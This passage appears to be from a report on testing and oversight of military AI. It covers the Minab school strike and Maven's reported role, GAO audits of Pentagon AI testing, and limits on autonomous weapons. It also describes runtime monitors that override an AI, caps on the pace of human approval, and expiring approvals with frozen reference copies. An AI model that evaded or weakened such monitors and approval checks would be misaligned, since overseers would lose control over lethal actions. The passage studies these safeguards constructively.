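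The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. According to Brumfiel (2026), satellite images show that a wall separating the two sites went up between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The school also had a website.

An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The database continued to list the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and officials later reviewed the site several times without correcting the entry. In July 2026, US senator Kaine wrote to the defence secretary to ask why the school had stayed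 on the target list for years (Kaine, 2026).

Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting databases flagged some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. Senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway, and two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

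Analysts had started to update the records before the war but did not finish. They began with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites largely unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). That order makes sense for finding a missile launcher, which may have moved since the day before. But a building's recorded location can stay correct for decades after its use has changed.

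Reports differ on how old the intelligence was. CNN's sources said that much of it, including the data on the base, was more than ten years old. The New York Times reported that officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images from 2019 should have shown the playground visible in 2018, so the details reported so far are inconsistent.

#### Whether a search could have found the school

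The missed condition was a site whose use had changed but whose coordinates had not. Analysts could have found it by comparing the target list with recent satellite images and public information about schools and clinics. If each comparison took half an hour, 13 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in a week. Some cases would have taken longer, and a school inside a guarded compound may be hard to identify from above, but this school had its own entrance and a playground.

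Testers could also have examined the whole targeting process instead of its parts. They could add 50 sites that used to be military but are now schools, clinics or homes to a copy of the database, have officers prepare strikes under a realistic deadline, and count how many of the 50 reach the final list. Separate tests of each part could miss the problem, because the missile may hit its coordinates, the software may display each record correctly, and the database may flag old entries, yet the school could still end up on the list.

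Maven's accuracy at recognising objects in images has little bearing on Minab, because the known mistake was in a record of what the building was.

#### The pace of the campaign and the part played by AI

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared targets beforehand, so this average doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking each one. But officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming attack had left less time to finalise the target list.

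In the war on Iran, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform that combines more than 150 sources of data. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the system was used to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Maven includes Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said in an interview that he did not know whether or how the company's software had been used to select targets in Iran.

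The fullest account of AI's role comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises it. Officials at Central Command, which ran the campaign, said some personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. For reasons that are unclear, these personnel had expected it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets.

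A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that no evidence showed a software fault at Minab, and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often develop their own understanding of what the tools do, which can differ from what the contract describes.

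Others blame human mistakes. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that "humans — not AI" were responsible, because people had maintained the outdated data that went into Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people kept final authority over what to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

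These accounts are more compatible than they sound. If the record had been correct, the school would probably not have been on the list. Officers working by hand from the same wrong record might have made the same mistake, and slow manual targeting has produced many such errors. AI could still have made the strike more likely, because it let officers process more targets in the time available and may have led some of them to think that a check had taken place when it had not. The public evidence supports both possibilities but does not show that either was decisive.

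The mistaken expectation about Maven also exposed a gap in testing. If the system's requirements did not include checking for stale data, testers working from them had no reason to examine it. They could have found the gap by asking officers what they relied on Maven to do, then testing whether it did those things. Palantir has since changed the software so that it re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. This suggests that such a check was possible, although it does not show that the company had promised one. The new check needs its own tests, because officers may rely on it even more than they did on the old software.

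The Minab site also had no review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff who do this work by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Such a review was not mandatory, so a full team might not have examined the site either.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Patriot crews had seconds to decide and the planners for Iran had much longer, but in both cases a person's approval added little protection unless that person had independent information and time to use it.

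#### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by early December, so all these accounts depend on anonymous officials, satellite images and partial statements. An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted findings in April. One US official told CNN that the report had been delayed since then because investigators needed to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would hold the report back until after the November elections.

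As of July, the Pentagon had also not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, according to sources who spoke to CNN. They said the review could have gone ahead alongside the inquiry. The US official disagreed, saying the inquiry was meant to replace the review.

### Automatic targeting in Ukraine

Ukrainian companies have built semi-autonomous drones and used them in combat against Russia. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. In his view, it works better in large offensives where targets are in the open. Hidden vehicles, which might be an edge case on a test range, are therefore the norm on the current front.

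Matviyuk's figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from one developer and doesn't include the number of attempts, a breakdown by type of camouflage or the rate of false detections. Still, his company sells such drones and wants to make them more autonomous, so he has little reason to understate how well they work.

All the Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times, including Aero Center, leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. Matviyuk said this was meant to avoid hitting civilians. An operator who can see the target through the drone's camera may notice a child or a school bus. Officers approving a cruise missile strike may have only coordinates and a description from a database, which is what Matviyuk thinks happened at Minab, although he has no inside knowledge of that strike. Human approval can therefore mean checking the target itself or only rereading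 its database record, and only a check of the target could have revealed that the record was wrong.

Operators can rely too much on AI even when a drone's camera shows them the target. An operator may see a blurred shape for two seconds, in a box labelled "tank", and approve an attack. To measure how well operators catch the system's mistakes, testers could put wrong labels on some recorded videos and count how often operators reject them.

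### Limits of evidence from incidents

Incident reports describe how a system failed, but rarely how often it fails. Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the number of uses, and armies seldom publish either. For the 2003 shootdowns, however, the Defense Science Board gave the number of flights. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500. That rate reflects a particular mix of traffic, equipment and crews, so it is of little use for predicting the rate in a future war.

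Applying the same calculation to Minab assumes that someone has checked the other 999 of 1,000 targets and found them all correct. On that assumption, one wrong target would be an error rate of 0.1%, with an upper limit of about 0.5% at 95% confidence. But while a strike on a school full of children will attract attention, a strike on an empty warehouse that the database lists as a barracks may never do so, and the true error rate could be much higher than the public cases suggest.

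Failures can also stay hidden when no event exposes them. Any Patriot battery that ran for more than 20 hours in 1991 had the same fault as the one at Dhahran, but the fault would have caused no harm unless a Scud arrived. Counting only the Dhahran disaster would make the fault look far rarer than it was.

Successes are just as hard to count. If an AI system correctly removes 20 schools from a target list but misses one, the public may hear only about the miss. Advocates of military AI could be right that it prevents more mistakes than it causes, but they need records of both to show it.

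To look beyond single cases, Shabibi studied US strikes in Somalia, where the Pentagon first deployed Project Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, finds that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the companion article in The Intercept, adds that there is also no evidence that AI made targeting more accurate.

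This is useful evidence against the claim that AI had already made strikes safer, but weaker evidence that AI caused the additional deaths. A comparison of two periods cannot by itself separate the effect of AI from other changes. For example, if an army doubles its strikes, civilian deaths can double even though deaths per strike stay the same. Rules for approving strikes, the intensity of the fighting and the quality of casualty reporting can change too. A stronger study would compare similar strikes planned with and without AI in the same months, but this would require military records that outsiders do not have.

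Even a careful inquiry may not settle the cause of an incident. The Defense Science Board's task force had access to classified material and briefings from the Army, the Air Force and the Patriot's manufacturer, but often found too little data to identify the exact causes of the 2003 incidents. When several safeguards fail together, investigators can reasonably disagree about which failure mattered most. Their conclusion also affects who pays, who loses a job and who has to change a product, so the people with the most information often have a reason to favour one explanation.

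The missed test looks more obvious in hindsight than it was. A test that would have saved the barracks is easy to design once investigators know that running time matters, but before the attack running time was one of hundreds of possible factors. In all three cases, though, someone had already noticed part of the problem, and acting on those warnings would have required no new search. Israeli officers had measured the shifting range gate, exercises had shown that aircraft identification was poor, and an analyst had recorded the changes at Minab.

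That pattern may not hold for military failures in general. After a disaster, investigators look for earlier warnings, and cases with ignored warnings attract more attention. Many similar warnings may have turned out to be wrong or harmless. To learn how well warnings predict failures, an army would have to record all of them, including those that came to nothing.

Secrecy slows this kind of learning inside the military as well as outside it. After the Minab strike, investigators interviewed the service members involved. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command then restricted the details to a handful of officers, even though other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes.

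## Audits and policy records: how much testing is done

Armed forces publish few test results for their AI systems, but auditors can still check whether anyone has the staff to review the tests, whether the rules require them, and whether a project plans to monitor its system in use. The most detailed public audits come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which published three on the Department of Defense between December 2025 and October 2026. According to these audits, the department is short of people to oversee testing while it tries to adopt AI faster.

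### Ten AI projects

For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, auditors surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from June to August 2025 and gives the main answers:

| Question | Answers |
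|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in using the system in operations? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Will someone monitor its outputs continuously after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |
| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |

The tenets, six guidelines from a 2021 Pentagon memo, cover areas including oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the memo shows what the department wants but is not a formal instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. She added that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of the answers.

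The six offices that had identified risks may be in a better position than the four that had not, because almost any system fails in some conditions and an office that knows of no risks may not have looked hard. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because the Pentagon's plan to keep testing autonomous systems after it accepts them works only if someone monitors them.

Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, as the auditors cautioned. By February 2026 the Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects, and officials thought the true number was higher. Even if the ten were a random sample, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with about 7% to 65% of all projects giving that answer, or roughly 25 to 246 of the 378.

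The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help such projects, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four Pentagon organisations said that during the gap they ran into problems that more collaboration could have eased.

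Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports two complaints from the survey that bear directly on testing: the Marine Corps said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force said that suppliers did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms behind their models. Testers can search for failures in a model without seeing inside it, as the researchers did with the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. But if they don't know which pictures a model was trained on, they can't be sure that their test pictures weren't among them.

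The auditors recommended giving the council a written charter and addressing the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. Officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while their office was being restructured.

### The operational test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is the Pentagon's independent judge of whether new weapons work. The Army, Navy and Air Force run most of the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes and assesses whether the testing was adequate.

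In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that was redundant or that the law did not require. Military Times (2026) reports that the order cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, shows where the posts went and how many came back:

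| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The May 2025 figures for the separate areas add up to only 89. The other 37 posts were probably in units that the reorganisation closed. Cyber assessment has regained almost all its posts, while land warfare has about a quarter of the posts it had.

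The office also oversees fewer programmes. Its list held between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in 2025. Some of the 92 removed programmes had finished testing, and others had merged or ended, so the drop does not mean that 92 weapons went untested. The office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. These figures leave out military staff and include administrators, so they are only a rough measure of workload.

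Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, or programmes in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare. A reviewer who knows little about jamming may not notice that a drone's test plan leaves out the kind an enemy is most likely to use. When work on a support contract stopped, the office also had trouble getting test data for about two months.

Coverage is lowest for the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route that lets the services skip some of the usual weapons-buying steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such efforts, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work. Its staff feared that the services could use the fast route to avoid operational and live-fire testing. The services may still test some of the other 95 or so efforts thoroughly, but without this office checking the tests.

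The auditors warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", a phrase that Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also quoted. They did not identify a case of this happening, but that is only slightly reassuring, because the audit ended about a year after the cuts began and there are no records of undocumented problems to count.

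Audits like these measure process, which is a poor guide to how often a system fails. Suppose two drones each have an approved test plan, a full report and a signed review, but one passed all 30 of its trials and the other passed all 3,000. An auditor who checks the paperwork would rate them equally, although the upper limits on their failure rates are 9.5% and 0.1%. A third drone with no paperwork might be more reliable than either. Auditors could make audits a much better guide by also recording how many trials each system had, in what conditions, and how many it failed.

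### Test policies

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published in December 2025, examines whether the Pentagon's rules help testers do their job. The auditors compared the rules with four practices of companies that develop complex products quickly. These companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles, ask users for feedback throughout, and use digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a particular product.

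The rules for software and urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but the rules for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons, largely did not. The auditors also reviewed documents from eight weapon programmes and found no evidence that any had implemented them.

The Pentagon's test policies did not specify whether government testers should have access to a contractor's digital twin, a simulated copy of the system. Of the gaps in the policies, this one matters most for edge-case testing, because a program that searches for failures needs such a copy and often only the contractor has one. Without access, testers must build their own model or rely on live trials, which are far fewer.

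The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the Navy refused to require test plans with a formal process for user feedback, because its policy already tells programmes to work with fleet operators. Carrying out all 13 would not guarantee a search for rare failures, because a programme could involve testers early and test in cycles but try only ordinary conditions each time.

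In November 2025, Hegseth told the Pentagon to modernise its test facilities, streamline test requirements and reduce oversight of testing. The auditors had already sent the Pentagon their draft, so they did not assess how these changes would affect the problems they had found.

### Thirty days to adopt a new model

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 applies the same priorities to AI. It calls for an "AI first" force and aims to deploy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of their public release. It also creates a board that can waive testing and other requirements that are not imposed by law. GAO's October report notes that the strategy directs the department to measure how new AI affects its missions and to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military uses.

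Thirty days is enough for some kinds of testing. A range that runs four trials a day could complete 120 in that time, and if none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 2.5%. Language models can answer test questions much faster than that, but someone has to check the answers. Ten officers checking 50 answers each per day could check 10,000 in 20 working days. If they found no errors, the upper limit on the failure rate for that kind of question would be about 0.03%.

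But officers will use the model for many kinds of question, and each needs its own test. That would leave little time to search for failures, fix them and search again, or to see how tired staff use the model during an exercise. The testing then has to be repeated when a newer model arrives a few months later.

The automated evaluation system that the Defense Innovation Unit asked for in March 2026 could ease this problem, because testers could write a set of missions once and run every new model through it. They would still need to search again for failures in each model, because the repaired Go programs withstood the old attacks but lost to new ones, and developers who know the missions may tune their models to them.

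The Pentagon promised in June 2026 to test Agent Network rigorously, but that promise is hard to assess from outside. The department could make this easier, without publishing the agents' weaknesses, by disclosing which tasks it had tested, how many trials it had run, who had checked the results and what it would count as a failure.

### The removal of public test reports

On 30 July 2026, the test office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a military identity card, which requires an FBI background check. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports the Pentagon's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences.

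This concern is reasonable. A list of a system's edge cases would help an enemy defeat it, and AI makes it easier to assemble such a list from hundreds of reports.

Security is a weaker reason for hiding reports that anyone could download for years, because foreign intelligence services have had ample time to save copies. Responsible Statecraft reported that the Pentagon had removed only the pages that led to the reports, and that many reports still opened for anyone with the direct link. POGO, a watchdog group, also points to a law that requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website, and says it is unclear how a wish for better security could override that law.

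Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth that public reports help ensure the military fixes serious defects before they hurt its own troops. Military Times notes that Congress has used the reports to decide which programmes to fund. Members of Congress can still get information in other ways, but outside engineers and journalists have lost one of their main sources.

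The Pentagon could publish the number of trials, whether the system met its requirements and whether the office considered the tests adequate, while keeping the conditions that caused failures in a restricted annex. Some risk would remain, since an enemy could learn from a poor overall score alone which systems to probe for weaknesses.

### Rules in Britain, NATO and China

Britain has put more of its policy into binding form than the United States, whose tenets rest on a memo. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on "dependable AI". It covers AI systems from planning through testing and use to disposal, and requires more senior approval for riskier projects. Each main part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who is accountable for how it applies the rules.

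The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes the governance, risk management and training that the ministry is setting up to carry out the binding directive, so the system was still taking shape a year after the directive was issued. The report is the ministry's account of its own work, whereas GAO reports to Congress and can criticise the Pentagon freely.

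NATO's members agreed on principles for military AI in 2021. Under the reliability principle, each application should have well-defined uses and be tested for them throughout its life. The principles leave much of the testing and certification to member states, so they give little indication of how much testing is done.

Less is known about testing in China, which has no public counterpart to GAO's audits. In a 2021 position paper for a United Nations meeting on weapons, the Chinese government called for human control over weapons that use AI, but outsiders can't tell whether its military tests AI more or less than the American military does. The shortcomings of American testing are better known partly because American auditors publish them.

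### The argument over speed

Hegseth has argued openly for speed. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon should accept more failed or flawed purchases so that troops are in less danger from a lack of equipment. In January he said that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend.

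People do die because of delays. At Dhahran, the corrected Patriot software arrived a day too late. In 2025 the Pentagon expected 79 of its major weapon programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. Tests are often not the main cause of delay, though. GAO calls them a "canary in the coal mine" because they tend to expose unrealistic plans that would have caused trouble anyway.

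A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a new system for shooting down drones would save three soldiers a month, and further tests would delay it by six months. The delay costs 18 lives. Suppose also that the tests have a 20% chance of finding a deadly fault that would otherwise stay in the system. On average, the wait saves lives only if such a fault would kill more than

18 / 0.20 = 90

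people before someone noticed and fixed it. A fault that lets a few extra drones through is unlikely to kill that many. A fault in a system that chooses targets could: at least 157 people died in the strike at Minab, whatever part AI played in it. The case for speed is therefore much stronger for a defensive system than for one that selects buildings to bomb. Those who bear the risk also differ, since soldiers gain most from early fielding and civilians may suffer most from a wrong target.

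Supporters of speed also argue that use produces evidence no test range can provide. Heat at Fort Irwin and camouflage in Ukraine both revealed weaknesses that matter in practice. But someone has to record that evidence, as Israeli commanders did with their Patriots and American commanders did not. Three of the ten offices in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems, which weakens the argument for learning from use.

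Critics mainly worry that the Pentagon is weakening the safeguards that would make rapid adoption tolerable. In September 2026, senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that it seemed to be prioritizing rapid adoption and experimentation over governance. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations. On this view, good testing speeds adoption because troops are more willing to use equipment they trust. That is plausible, but the critics have not shown that the cuts have already put a defective AI system into service.

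The Pentagon could settle much of the dispute by recording, for each serious fault, whether the developer, an independent tester or a user found it, how much harm it had done by then, and how long the repair took. If users of fast-track systems rarely found serious faults that independent tests would have caught, Hegseth's case would be much stronger. The Pentagon could also compare the 15 fast-track efforts under the test office's oversight with the 95 or so outside it. It would need to compare similar systems, because the office may have kept the largest or riskiest ones on its list.

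## Restricting the task: what narrower use makes testable

When a drone could face more situations than an army has tested, the army can run more tests or restrict how the drone is used. A rule that it may fly only by day, over farmland and against one kind of tank removes most of the combinations of light, terrain and target that testers would otherwise have to try. The tests can then support a strong claim about the drone's reliability in the remaining combinations, as long as it stays within the rule.

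### The narrowing calculation

Suppose testers describe the drone's encounters with 15 factors at four levels each, which gives about 1.07 billion combinations. The army then fixes ten of the factors. It can choose six itself: flying height, speed, camera, terrain, hour of the day and type of target. It can measure four more before launch: cloud, wind, snow depth and visibility. Camouflage, smoke, jamming, nearby civilian vehicles and the direction the tank faces are still free to vary, so the number of combinations is

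4^5 = 1,024.

Showing a failure rate below 1% in each of the 1,024 combinations requires 299 runs per combination without a failure, or 306,176 runs in total. A simulator that completes 1,000 runs a second would need about five minutes, compared with ten years for the full billion combinations. The same test would take 210 years at four live flights a day, so live flights can only be used to check the simulator's results. A covering array of 64 flights includes every combination of settings for any three of the five factors, and the test range could complete it in 16 days.

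Even a drone that fails once in 10,000 runs will fail about 31 times in 306,176 runs, so the testers will have to allow some failures.

An army can exclude snow from the conditions it tests by forbidding flights in snow, but it cannot exclude jamming this way, because the enemy decides whether to jam. Testers should therefore keep varying the factors that the enemy controls.

The limits also have to hold in use. If the drone fails in 0.1% of encounters inside its limits and 50% of those outside, and 2% of encounters fall outside, its overall failure rate is

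0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1%.

One breach in every 50 encounters is enough to break a 1% requirement, however good the tests were.

### Targets, place and time

Warships have carried narrowly limited automatic weapons for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without an operator choosing the target. It fires only at short range, and its targets are fast objects heading for the ship, usually against open sea and sky, so it does not have to deal with barns, tractors or snow.

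The crew still has to use the gun correctly. During a 1996 exercise in the Pacific, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Both aviators survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range.

The main US rules on such weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires three senior officials to approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but it does not ban them. War on the Rocks points out that it also does not require a human to take part in each decision.

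Ship-defence guns usually don't need this extra review. The directive exempts weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises the weapons and they target equipment, not people.

Whether or not a weapon is exempt, it must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator. For the drone, the limits might be one valley and a 4 p.m. cutoff. The time limit matters because a longer mission can pass through more combinations of conditions, and their order matters. A mission that passes through two of the 1,024 combinations has about a million possible sequences. One that passes through three has 1.07 billion, as many as there were combinations before the army fixed anything.

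The directive also classifies drones by how their targets are chosen. If an operator selects a particular formation of tanks and the drone attacks only that formation, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the operator tells the drone to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous. This distinction is also useful for testing, because the second drone has to reject every other vehicle in the area.

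These rules cover only weapon systems. They probably do not cover a planning aid or a target database, although a mistake in either can lead to a wrongful strike.

The Department of Defense has loosened its limits. Its 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from choosing new targets after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 version omits that rule. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and target only equipment. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

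More changes may follow. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in autonomous weapons policy.

### Certifying one task at a time

Armies let people qualify for one task at a time, and the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends something similar for machines. In task-based certification, testers check whether a system can do particular tasks a mission requires. They break difficult tasks into smaller ones and measure accuracy, speed and safety on each. The military can then field the system for the tasks it has passed and withhold approval for the rest.

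The drone might be certified separately for flying to an area and back, reporting vehicles, following a tank that an analyst has picked, and striking that tank. Choosing and striking a tank without an analyst would be a fifth task, and the drone could do useful work for years without being certified for it.

Certifying each task separately doesn't guarantee a reliable mission. If a strike mission requires four tasks in a row and each fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the mission fails 3.9% of the time. To keep the mission's failure rate below 1%, each task has to fail less than about 0.25% of the time. Showing this takes 1,197 trials per task without a failure, instead of 299.

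The comparison with people also has limits, because someone who learns to drive in Nevada can usually drive in Oregon, while Shaya's radar network did badly once the surroundings changed. A certificate for a learned system therefore has to state the conditions it covers as well as the task.

The guidebook acknowledges that realistic scenarios take time and money to build, and that judging complex decisions is partly subjective. Testers can count how often a drone loses a tank it is following, but they will find it harder to agree on whether a plan to encircle a town was good.

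### A monitor that can take over

Runtime assurance is a way to enforce limits during operation. A simpler, separately checked monitor watches the AI and can override it. The Department of Defense describes the monitor as a deterministic "wrapper" around the AI, meaning the monitor always responds to the same input in the same way. If something goes wrong, the monitor puts the system into a safe state.

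The monitor has to act while the system can still reach the safe state. At each check, it determines whether the backup could still prevent a breach if the AI stayed in control until the next check. If so, the AI continues; otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

Keeping the drone inside a boundary is a simple case. Suppose it flies at 20 metres a second, the monitor checks twice a second, and the drone can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Before it stops, it could travel

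20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 60 metres.

With another 15 metres for navigation error, the monitor has to take control 75 metres before the boundary. At 30 metres a second, that distance rises to about 143 metres. The calculation doesn't depend on how the AI works, so engineers can retrain the model without redesigning the monitor.

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system works in much the same way, with a human pilot in place of the AI. It compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and calculates whether an emergency pull-up would still clear the ground. When the margin is almost gone, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It waits until then to avoid interrupting pilots who are flying low on purpose. The US Air Force, which began fielding the system in 2014, credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

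The system works well partly because its job is simple. Engineers know how an F-16 climbs, the terrain stays as mapped, and pulling up almost always makes a low-flying jet safer. A monitor for target recognition could reject any supposed tank less than five metres long, which would rule out many tractors but not a bus.

A safe state also has to exist. A strike drone can hold its fire and fly home. But if the monitor switches off a ship's gun while a missile is approaching, the missile may hit the ship.

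Runtime assurance also helps with edge-case testing, because testers can try more dangerous situations when a backup is ready to prevent a crash. But the monitor uses computing power, makes the system more complex and needs its own tests. According to the department, defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve each strike narrows the AI's task from deciding to recommending. Official policies are vague about how much checking this involves. The American directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, quotes a British standard of "context-appropriate human involvement" and a NATO one of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Testers cannot tell from any of these phrases what to measure.

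As the strike at Minab showed, a person's approval adds little unless they have independent information and enough time. They also need the authority to refuse.

Time is the easiest of these to turn into a limit. If a proper check takes three minutes, four analysts can make 80 checks an hour. An army could cap the system at 80 recommendations an hour and hold the rest in a queue. Without a cap, if the system produces 800 an hour, the analysts have 18 seconds to check each one.

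Research reviewed by Richard and colleagues supports such a cap. In studies of people who supervise remote vehicles or several machines at once, the time available was among the best predictors of how well they took over, and often mattered more than experience. More automation usually improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people worse at recovering when the automation failed. As a system becomes more reliable, people watch it less closely, so its rare failures are more likely to catch them unprepared.

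Military doctrine may be moving away from requiring human approval for each action. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The guidance envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An officer monitoring such a system has to notice a mistake and stop it in time because, without an approval step, the action goes ahead if the officer does nothing.

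### Approvals that expire

An approval can also be limited in time, which suits systems that change in use. Commanders could begin by using the reporting version of the drone in one valley. If analysts check every report against other evidence and find no mistakes in 299 independent cases, the army can make a claim about the drone's reliability in that valley in that season. It could then let the drone follow tanks, or move it to a second valley, and start a new count.

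Richard and colleagues suggest setting conditions under which evidence expires and making a named person or office responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The approval might lapse after 90 days, when the model changes, or when more than 3% of encounters look unfamiliar. They also describe keeping a frozen copy of the version that testers approved and giving it some of the same inputs as the system in service. If their outputs begin to differ, the system's stored memory may have changed its behaviour. Researchers have not yet established how large a difference should trigger a new test.

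Some rules already work partly this way. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on counter-drone weapons. Under the order, if tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

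This could speed up fielding without giving up the limits, but much depends on what counts as a material change. A new enemy decoy can make the old tests irrelevant even if the weapon itself stays the same.

### Narrower claims about AI agents

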